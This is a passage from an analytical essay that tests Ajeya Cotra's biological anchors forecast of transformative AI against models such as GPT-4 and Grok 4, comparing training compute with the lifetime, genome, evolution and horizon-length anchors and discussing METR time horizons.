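| GPT-4 | 2.7 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| GPT-4.5 | 4.6 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.9 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
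| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |

The range widens by about two-thirds of an order of magnitude each year, so newer models are harder to place than older ones. By comparison, a threefold error in Grok 4's training compute moves it by only half an order of magnitude. Using release dates also places the models slightly too high, since developers settle on their methods months before release. Using a date six months earlier lowers the result by a factor of 1.7 at 3x a year.

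The next table compares GPT-4 and Grok 4 with Cotra's medians. The middle columns give each model's distance from the median in orders of magnitude, with a minus sign if it falls short. The last column gives the yearly gain at which Grok 4 would match the median.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | GPT-4 at 3x | Grok 4 at 1.3x | Grok 4 at 3x | Grok 4 at 6x | Gain needed for Grok 4 to match |
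|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | −0.4 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +3.6 | 1.15x |
| Lifetime, discounting low values | 10²⁸ | −1.4 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +2.6 | 1.8x |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | −4.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 7.2x |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | −6.9 | −6.2 | −4.4 | −2.9 | 23x |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | −7.9 | −7.2 | −5.4 | −3.9 | 36x |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | −11.4 | −10.7 | −8.9 | −7.4 | 180x |
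| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | −14.4 | −13.7 | −11.9 | −10.4 | 720x |

The lifetime hypothesis has two rows because Cotra raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP to account for transformative AI not having arrived yet. Depending on the rate used, Grok 4 either falls short of the 10²⁸ median or exceeds it several hundredfold, and the short-horizon median is either a few years of growth away or almost within reach. Grok 4 is more than two orders of magnitude below the genome median at all three rates.

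These medians come from wide distributions. A model that passes a hypothesis's median does not refute the hypothesis, because half of the original probability was on higher requirements. A model below the median could also still exceed the true requirement.

The run extrapolated for late 2026 would be closer to the neural-network anchors. At 3x a year, its 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP converts to about 3 × 10³⁰, which is within a factor of four of the short-horizon median.

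### Whether one multiplier fits every task

All these conversions assume that the compute needed for transformative AI has fallen as fast as the compute needed for the tasks researchers measured. Nobody can check this until someone trains a transformative model. The measured rates come from classifying photographs, predicting text and answering benchmark questions, and a technique that helps with these may do little for other abilities.

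Cotra's formula multiplies the computation a model performs per subjective second by the horizon length and the number of data points needed. A training method that needs fewer data points for any kind of learning would therefore reduce the requirement under all her neural-network hypotheses. But Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that training this ability might require feedback over months or years. A method that only reduces the compute needed for text prediction would not help much with that. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, Grok 4 is even further from the long-horizon median than it appears in the table.

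The error could also go the other way. Cotra listed ways researchers might shorten the horizon, such as training a model on short reasoning steps and combining them into long arguments. She wrote that a more accurate version of her model would make short horizons more probable over time. Moving from her long-horizon median to her medium-horizon median cuts the requirement by 3.5 orders of magnitude, and a yearly rate measured on text prediction would not capture such a change.

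At MIRI's catch-up rate of 60x a year, Grok 4's training compute would convert to 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP and exceed even the medium-horizon median. This is weak evidence against the medium-horizon hypothesis, because a catch-up rate may not apply to whoever trains the first transformative model.

Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the large companies spend heavily on experiments to find which training recipes work, and a company without a rival's recipes gets less from the same FLOP. If xAI's methods were a year behind the average when it trained Grok 4, the 3x conversion would give 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁹.

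### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Developers usually do this after pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Cotra's formula includes the computation a model performs while it acts and waits for feedback, so the total should include the FLOP used to generate the model's attempts.

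Published figures may leave out some of the compute used after pre-training. Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately in its database, and it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, as one training run. Until late 2024, this made little difference because most developers used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything afterwards, but it matters more now. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but that ratio alone does not give a number of FLOP.

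Chip hours can mislead here too, because reinforcement learning involves generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Suppose xAI had divided Grok 4's 246 million chip hours equally between the two. At the midpoint of each range, pre-training would account for 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reinforcement learning for about half as much, despite the equal chip hours. The total would be only a third of Epoch's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the assumed utilisation may be too low for xAI.

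Reinforcement learning also makes training more efficient, and this gain is easy to count twice. Epoch estimates that with newer reasoning techniques, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training can match a model that would otherwise need $200 million of pre-training. It says this tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. A yearly rate based on data that include reasoning models already contains the saving. If the rate comes from pre-training alone, the conversion needs an extra factor of about ten, which would raise Grok 4 from 1.2 × 10²⁹ to about 10³⁰ FLOP at 3x a year.

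A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's compute total should then include the compute used to train the larger model. A forecast of when someone can first afford transformative AI should include it if the smaller model could not have been trained otherwise, because the developer has to pay for both training runs.

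## The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors against GPT-4-era models

Three of Cotra's hypotheses are based on biological quantities: the computation in one human life, the information in the human genome, and the computation in all of animal evolution. GPT-4 and its successors used far less training compute than the genome and evolution anchors require. Their training compute has reached the lifetime anchor's range, so they provide something close to a direct test of that anchor only.

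### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor multiplies an assumed brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much compute, and Grok 4's about 500 times as much. If developers' training methods were as efficient as a child's brain, either run would have been large enough to produce the equivalent of a capable adult.

Cotra did not expect methods to be that efficient, so she put her median about three orders of magnitude higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. One reason was that existing models trained on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take about 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read at human speed, and AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. She also thought babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, language and physics that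 a model has to learn. Her third reason was a comparison in which human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She called her choice of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary.

The data gap has widened since then. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, which implies about 16 trillion tokens, or more than 5,000 lifetimes of non-stop reading. Training on this much data is feasible because the model does little computation per token. At three tokens a second, roughly a person's reading speed, it performs about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, some 400 times less than Cotra's estimate for the brain.

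This is close to the scenario in which Cotra found the lifetime hypothesis most plausible, where a model needs only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second and is trained on a problem where each data point covers one to ten seconds. She thought such a small model was quite unlikely to be enough, because it would have to be much more efficient than the brain, and that such a short horizon was somewhat unlikely to be enough. Developers have now built models of roughly this kind, but it is not yet known whether one can be transformative.

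The lifetime anchor hypothesis is hard to refute quickly because it allows such a wide range of compute requirements. Cotra gave her upward adjustment a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail towards high requirements. If we ignore that tail and her correction for transformative AI not having arrived yet, GPT-4 had about a 47% chance of being large enough for transformative AI, and Grok 4 about 65%. These figures convert each model's training compute to 2020 algorithms at 3x a year. Neither model was transformative, which is only moderate evidence against the hypothesis.

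*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) argues that Cotra should not have increased the anchor's compute estimate at all. An estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain already converts the work of neurons into chip operations, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. As an analogy, the post says a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying the 200 kilowatts by another 1,000 because human machines are generally less efficient than natural ones would make no sense.

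The post even suggests that the right adjustment is probably downwards, because an engineer who understands a brain circuit doesn't have to simulate its neurons. If thirty neurons produce a steady rhythm, for example, one line of code with a sine function can replace them. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues for a smaller estimate of the brain's computation, which would lower the anchor further. It concludes that an ordinary gaming graphics card could probably run a human-level AI at human speed.

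*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks and that nobody has worked it out yet, so GPT-4 is not a test of this version of the hypothesis. Once someone works out the algorithm, according to the post, training could plausibly cost less than $10 million. This also answers Cotra's objection that companies would already have paid for such a cheap and valuable system, since they can't use an algorithm that nobody knows. For existing algorithms, the data gap justifies some upward adjustment. Training runs well above 10²⁴ FLOP have not produced transformative AI, which is good evidence that the unadjusted anchor is too low for current methods.

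Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks the brain has no such secret. In 2022 he proposed that the capability of the best systems, whether animals or machines, is roughly proportional to total training compute:

**capability ∝ computation per step × number of training steps**

An animal's life up to maturity counts as its training run. Cannell estimated the total compute used in that period for several animals and compared them with AI systems. The table shows some of his pairs. The last row adds GPT-4, which came out after his comparison.

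| Brain | Computation up to maturity | AI system | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | AlexNet, image classifier | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | VPT, Minecraft player | 5 × 10²² |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ | Chinchilla, language model | 6 × 10²³ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

His human total is ten times Cotra's because he puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Using this model, he expected AI to become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and he gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032. He described GPT-4 as an early form of AGI, with broader knowledge than any one person but less skill than human experts at carrying out work.

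The comparison is suggestive, but Cannell chose the examples and ranked them by his own judgement, and there is no common test for a bee and an image classifier. Some animals also fit badly. Long-finned pilot whales have about twice as many neurons in the cerebral cortex as people do. Cannell explains the mismatch by the whales' faster maturation and the poorer learning environment of the open ocean. He may be right, but a model that needs a separate explanation for each exception is harder to refute. Capability also can't be strictly proportional to raw training compute in AI models, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, the more capable model, with less compute than GPT-4.5. However, Cannell limits his claim to systems with sufficiently efficient learning algorithms.

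Gwern, another independent writer, had made a similar argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), though his case rests mainly on GPT-3's behaviour and how smoothly language models improve with size. He sees intelligence as the result of applying simple units and learning rules to varied experience at a large enough scale, and he compares human brains to scaled-up primate brains.

GPT-4 is some evidence for these writers' view. Language models became useful across a wide range of subjects when trained with roughly the compute of one to twenty human lifetimes, which the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses gave little reason to expect. But breadth is weak evidence of human-like efficiency, because a person who had read for thousands of lifetimes would also know about many subjects. The lifetime figure was a better guide to when broadly useful models would appear than to how much compute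 transformative AI requires.

### The genome anchor

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome fits into about 750 million bytes. Cotra uses this number of bytes as the number of parameters that training has to find. She reasons that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, a much smaller search than one through all possible brains.

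She still assumes that the finished model runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She sets the horizon between one and 32 subjective years, comparable to the length of a generation, with a midpoint of about five years or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. With one data point per parameter, the requirement is

**10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ FLOP**

Her full calculation, which uses a scaling rule for the amount of data, has a median of 3 × 10³³.

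The hypothesis can mean two things. Researchers might design a model with only 750 million parameters that does millions of operations per parameter at every step, where ordinary networks do between 1 and 100. Cotra doubted this, because researchers would need to know how a genome builds a brain or invent something equally good. Alternatively, researchers might train an ordinary network mostly on short tasks, and the genome would indicate how many long-horizon examples they need to add. She found this more believable. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* mentions the more basic objection that the genome is comparable to the code programmers write, so it is weak evidence of how much a model has to learn.

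Every model so far falls well short of the genome median, so the hypothesis didn't predict that any of them would be transformative. Cotra tested it in 2020 on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as quickly as a person. She assumed the model would need at least a tenth of a mouse brain's computation, or 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and about three billion parameters. Mice have about as many base pairs as people, so the genome hypothesis again requires 750 million data points, each an hour long.

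| How much data the model needs | Hour-long data points | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the genome hypothesis implies | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10²³ | $2 million to $3 million |
| As for an ordinary network | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²⁵ | $200 million |

Cotra gives $2.25 million for the first row, though her inputs multiply to $2.7 million. Researchers could afford either amount and had tried, without much success, to build models that learn new skills this way. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome hypothesis. The failure would not be surprising under the ordinary estimate, because nobody had a good reason to spend $200 million on a model that learns video games.

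GPT-3, which OpenAI announced shortly before Cotra finished her report, already complicated this argument. When a user puts a few examples of a task in the prompt, GPT-3 can often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern treats this as real learning to learn, which emerged because OpenAI made the model 117 times larger than GPT-2 and trained it on varied text. Cotra was less impressed because she thought a person could do most of the tasks from the description alone in under a minute, so GPT-3 hadn't shown that it could learn anything that takes people longer.

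Better in-context learning in later models weakens her objection but provides little support for the genome hypothesis. The two amounts of compute in the table happen to be close to those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. A model of GPT-3's size learning a new game in an hour would have favoured the genome hypothesis, because such a model was far too small by the ordinary estimate. From GPT-4 onwards, models have enough compute by both estimates, so a newer model that passes the test can't show which estimate was right.

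OpenAI also didn't train either model on hour-long learning episodes. In-context learning came from predicting the next token, a very short-horizon task. If such training is enough for a model to learn new skills efficiently, a transformative model may not need many examples that last for years, which would mainly support the short-horizon hypothesis. The genome hypothesis, by contrast, assumes that some long-horizon training is unavoidable.

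The second reading of the hypothesis resembles current practice, in which developers pre-train a model and then do a smaller amount of training on longer tasks. This supports the idea of mixing horizons, but it gives no reason to think the number of long examples should match the number of bytes in a genome.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra estimated the computation of evolution at 10⁴¹ FLOP by multiplying the time since neurons appeared, roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, by the amount of computation happening at any one time. She based the second number on nematodes, which are tiny worms. About 10²¹ of them are alive at once, and she assumed that each performs 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's human population performs slightly less, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

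This number makes sense only as an upper bound. Treating it as the likely requirement assumes that engineers can do no better than natural selection. Cotra points out that selection was wasteful. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, which was probably far more than an efficient search would use, and luck often decided which animals survived. Developers can use smaller populations and give clearer feedback.

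Even the evolution anchor may be too low to serve as an upper bound. Cotra gave a 10% chance that the true requirement is higher and thought 25% would be defensible. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main objections and the related numbers in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

| What the estimate counts | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All animal nervous systems (the original) | 10⁴¹ |
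| The same, plus a modest simulated environment | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, allowing for Earth having been lucky | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |
| Energy from the sun, at the physical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| The whole Earth, simulated molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |
| Energy from the sun, at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy from the sun, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The environment objection is that neurons evolved in response to a world, so rerunning evolution would require simulating that world too. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics Ahuja and Schmidt cite, adds that the simulated animals would need bodies with senses and limbs. The compute required depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Nuño Sempere's lower estimates, between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, are negligible next to the 10⁴¹ FLOP for the brains, but simulating every molecule would take so much compute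 that the brains would be negligible. Nobody knows how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up on this question after about 15 hours.

The allowance for luck comes from Ege Erdil. People can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so Earth's history may be an unusually quick success. A developer who repeated the process with the same computation might fail most of the time.

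Erdil also proposed the energy method, which converts the energy Earth has received from the sun into FLOP at the theoretical minimum energy per operation. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of a human brain or body instead, reasoning that most of nature is less efficient than either, and offered 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a better upper bound. Their numbers are hard to reproduce from this description. Earth receives about 2 × 10³³ joules of sunlight in 10¹⁶ seconds, and a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts could perform about 10⁴⁷ FLOP with that energy. Their result is right only if about a millionth of the sunlight counts, so it isn't a firm limit.

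These recomputations barely change Cotra's overall median, because the evolution hypothesis has only 10% of the weight and nearly all of its probability lies above the median requirement. On her schedule, lowering the anchor from 10⁴¹ to 2 × 10⁴⁰ brings the date under this hypothesis forward by two or three years, and raising it to 10⁴⁵ delays it by 10 to 16. These shifts mainly affect the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100. Hobbhahn suggests cutting the hypothesis's weight to 3% because evolutionary search is so inefficient, an option Ahuja and Schmidt also list. This would bring the overall forecast forward slightly.

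Recent models add almost no new evidence about the evolution anchor. Cotra had already compared it with AlphaStar, whose 10²³ FLOP of training amounts to less than one second of evolution. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish, but it could beat skilled people at StarCraft. At an evolutionary rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, GPT-4's training amounts to about two seconds of evolution and Grok 4's to less than a minute. Both models have a wider range of abilities than AlphaStar, but they are only further evidence against the idea that engineers need as much computation as evolution for any given skill, which was already untenable in 2020.

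The success of language models also doesn't show how much compute a developer would need to produce intelligence without human text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern observes that human writing is full of implicit logic, causality and history, which a model picks up as it learns to predict the text. Evolution had no such text to learn from. Because 10⁴¹ FLOP is an upper bound, a transformative model trained with far less would be consistent with it. Only a run of about that size that failed to produce a transformative model would count against it, and no developer has come anywhere near that scale.

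## Brain-sized networks and long training horizons against GPT-4 and its successors

Cotra put 65% of her weight on three hypotheses about training a neural network the size of a human brain. They share one formula and differ only in the effective horizon length. Recent models can therefore test both whether useful AI needs a network that large and whether it needs learning signals that take hours or years to arrive.

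### The formula

The training compute for a transformative model is

**training compute = F × H × K × P^α**

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Computation the model performs per subjective second | 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point | 1 second to 32 years |
| P | Number of parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| K and α | Constants that convert parameters into the number of data points needed | 1,700 and 0.8 |

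Cotra derived P, the number of parameters, from F, the number of operations a model performs per subjective second. For a language model, a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter per input, and she expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, so P is about 30 times smaller than F.

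With these values, P^α is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by K gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. If each data point covers 32 seconds, the requirement is

**10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP**

If each covers a year, which is 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, it is

**10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP**

These results are higher than the medians in Cotra's report. She calculated her medians from a full probability distribution for each quantity, so they need not equal the product of the central values. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives different medians.

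| Hypothesis | Range of H | Middle of the range | Formula with central values | Cotra's median | Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 10³² |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 10³⁷ |

The disagreement matters most for the short horizon. Adjusted for algorithmic progress of 3x a year, Grok 4's training compute is about two orders of magnitude below Cotra's median of 10³¹ FLOP, but more than three below the formula's 2 × 10³². Epoch AI also swaps two of the weights, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, which leaves the total at 65%.

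The rule for the number of data points can be checked against real models, counting each token as one data point. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the rule gives 1.7 trillion tokens, about six times the 300 billion OpenAI used. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.3 trillion, about a fifth of the roughly 16 trillion Meta used. Both errors are small next to the uncertainty about H.

Extrapolating to a network several hundred times larger is riskier. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, which came out of research at Epoch, describes DeepMind's Chinchilla work as the most careful measurement for language. In that work, the optimal amount of data rose in direct proportion to the number of parameters (α = 1). At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ data points. All three requirements would then rise about tenfold.

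### How large recent models are

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but its training compute limits how large it can be. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. GPT-4 therefore has at most 1.9 trillion active parameters if OpenAI used at least one token per parameter, and 300 billion if it used about 39, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. The table applies the same two assumptions to Grok 4. It also assumes that a model processes three tokens per subjective second, at two operations per active parameter.

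| Model or brain | Active parameters or synapses | FLOP per subjective second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| GPT-4 | 3 × 10¹¹ to 1.9 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² to 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10¹² to 9 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹² to 5.5 × 10¹³ |
| Mouse brain (Cotra) | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Human brain (Cotra) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Transformative model (Cotra) | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |

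Even at the top of its range, Grok 4 performs only about 1/180 of the computation per subjective second that Cotra expected a transformative model to need, and it has at most a thirtieth of the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters on any given token, so their total size may be several times larger, but the idle parameters don't add to F.

Network size has a large effect in the formula because a smaller network needs both less compute per data point and fewer data points. If F and P both shrink by a factor of 100, the requirement falls by a factor of 100^1.8, or about 4,000. Cotra's short-horizon median would drop from 10³¹ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4 would already exceed it by a factor of about 50, assuming algorithmic progress of 3x a year.

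Models far smaller than a brain now do programming work that takes a skilled person hours. This is good evidence that such work doesn't require 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, or even the 10¹⁵ that Cotra attributes to the brain. It is weaker evidence that transformative AI doesn't require that much, because programming uses only part of a person's brain. The rest handles things like vision, balance and movement, some of which a transformative system might also need.

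Newer models use far more computation on a hard question, mostly by writing more tokens. In Cotra's terms, writing 100,000 tokens before answering amounts to about nine subjective hours of work on the problem, but it does not make the network larger.

### Mice, bees and video games

The figures in the table show why Cotra's framework ranks the AI models of 2020 between bees and mice. GPT-3 performs about as many operations per subjective second as a mouse brain, but Cotra assumed that a model needs ten times as much computation as a brain to do equally well, so GPT-3 counts as a tenth of a mouse brain. By the same rule, Grok 4 counts as one to five mouse brains.

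Cotra did not expect a model and an animal of the same size to be good at the same things, so the comparison does not imply that a mouse could write software. Because evolution shaped mice to survive and reproduce, she expected a mouse-sized model trained specifically to learn new skills to be much better than a mouse at learning and worse at most of what mice do. A model trained on text should likewise outperform any animal at text.

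Language models can pick up a task from a few examples, but bees can also learn new skills quickly, so this ability alone doesn't place a model above a bee. A fairer comparison would use a skill that both developers and evolution have heavily optimised, such as recognising objects. Some critics of Cotra's model argue that artificial vision has reached the level of primates with far less computation than her formula implies. If they are right, the formula overestimates the compute needed for at least one evolved ability. Cotra herself cited object recognition and motor control as abilities that took much less computation to develop in machines than through evolution, though she applied that argument to the evolution anchor.

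Her estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person is more specific. (Her printed calculation uses 10¹¹ for the parameter count, which would give 4 × 10²⁶, but the result matches the three billion parameters in her text.) Leading models have been trained with that much compute since GPT-4, so passing this test would be little reason to lower the estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI.

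The estimate concerns a model that has learned how to learn. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) found that ordinary training on a single game is far slower. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, a person scores about 20 points after a few attempts. By the paper's extrapolation, even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions with the game to match that score, around 10,000 times as many as the person. The paper puts the gap at 100 to 1,000 times for the strategy game Dota 2.

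These networks started with no knowledge, while the people already knew how to see and had played other games. The researchers expected a smaller gap for models with useful earlier training. Cotra thought researchers were relatively unlikely to design a general learning algorithm as efficient as a person, and expected a transformative model to acquire a faster way of learning during training. She suspected this would require long horizons, because evolution had selected animals for their ability to learn, and each generation lasted months or years.

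### What short-horizon training can do

Customer service was Cotra's main example of the 5% or more of labour that short-horizon training could automate or speed up. A developer would train a language model on internet text, fine-tune it on call transcripts, then improve it with reinforcement learning from people's ratings. She thought the horizon would be much shorter than a call, because most of the difficulty lay in producing sensible English and the right reply usually depended on what the customer had just said.

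Developers built general-purpose chat assistants with much the same method. Her list also included booking appointments, finding citations, summarising papers, routine coding, and factory jobs such as gluing and tying knots. The coding tools she knew of ran on models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and suggested what a programmer might type next. Later models can write whole programs, so her expectation for coding was, if anything, too modest.

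The 5% is hard to check because it includes work that AI speeds up as well as work it takes over, and because it depends on what developers could build, whether or not building it would be profitable. Success at office work is also weak evidence of whether AI can do manual tasks such as gluing and tying knots.

METR time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, are a better measure, though only for certain kinds of task. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, explains it in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR collects tasks that take people from a few seconds to eight or ten hours, times people on many of them, and estimates the times for the rest. It publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

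| Model | Date | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The dates are release dates, except the last, which is when METR evaluated the model. The first four results come from METR's January 2026 table, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's older set gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

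METR (2026) cautions against reading these numbers as the share of work automated. A model with twice the time horizon may need human help half as often, but its failures are probably more complicated, so each takes a person longer to fix. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while much real work depends on colleagues and on things that happened months ago.

### Task length and horizon length

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used METR's results to test the hypotheses. He reasoned that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. Since transformative AI has not arrived, he concluded that "the 'seconds' anchor is ruled out."

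This conclusion comes from confusing the METR time horizon, which measures what a finished model can do, with effective horizon length, which describes its training. The two can be very different. In pre-training, GPT-4 received a signal after every token, or about three times per subjective second, and its later training used people's ratings of whole answers. Yet the finished model could do tasks that take people several minutes.

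Training horizons are easy to confuse with METR's measure because the two are related, and METR lists Cotra's report among earlier work on its measure. But the short-horizon hypothesis doesn't imply that a model able to do short tasks would be transformative. According to the hypothesis, training with signals that arrive within about 17 minutes can produce a transformative model if the network is large enough, using around 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. To rule it out, a developer would have to train such a model with much more compute than that and find that it wasn't transformative. Grok 4 used about a hundredth as much, assuming algorithms have become 3x more efficient each year since 2020.

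Models that handle long tasks after mostly short-horizon training make the hypothesis more plausible, because they show that skills learned from quick feedback can carry over to longer work. Cotra listed this as one reason the horizon might turn out short. In her example, a model trained to add small numbers may learn the rules of addition and then add numbers of any length.

Alexander also thinks transformative AI is unlikely to need a horizon of years, since most projects take less time or can be divided up. He points out that a company can do valuable work with employees who each stay for under a year. This is a reasonable argument about how long an AI has to work without a handover, but it is less convincing about training, because those employees arrive with skills that took decades to learn.

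He then cites the AI Futures team's guess that AI will start to seriously speed up its own development once it can do tasks that take a few weeks to a few months, and infers that all three of Cotra's anchors were off by at least an order of magnitude. This would not follow even if task length and horizon length were the same thing, because her three ranges together cover everything from one second to 32 years, and a few weeks to a few months falls within the long-horizon range.

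Part of his inference still holds. METR's results show that a model can do many tasks lasting minutes or hours without transforming the economy, so anyone who expected that level of competence to be enough was wrong. The results also give forecasters a way to state what a transformative model must be able to do, which Cotra's horizon length does not.

### Whether longer horizons need more compute

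Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to the horizon length. Hilton and colleagues tested something close to this with a toy problem, in which a small network labeled handwritten digits one at a time and earned a reward for each correct label. They then changed the training algorithm to credit each reward to a longer run of earlier answers, up to about 256, even though only the latest answer affected the reward.

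Spreading the credit adds noise to every update, and the network needs more examples to average it out. In theory the number of examples should be

**examples needed = a + b × horizon**

where *a* is the difficulty of the task itself and *b* reflects the noise. The results followed this line closely, except at the shortest horizons and for the larger networks. For long horizons the second term dominates, so doubling the horizon doubles the training, as in Cotra's formula. For short horizons the first term dominates and the horizon hardly matters.

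This supports the formula, though in a very simple setting. Each digit was independent of the one before, so the network never had to explore or plan ahead. The researchers also compared real games and found that a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. Longer horizons are a plausible explanation, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

*Elastic Horizon* (2026), which is about training AI agents to act over many steps, cites the finding to support letting the number of steps depend on what the agent can already do, rather than always using the maximum. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that a rating similar to those used for chess players could be extrapolated to larger training runs, but average game scores could not. It argues that reliable scaling laws do not exist for every environment. Some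 tasks may therefore have no values of K and α to extrapolate from.

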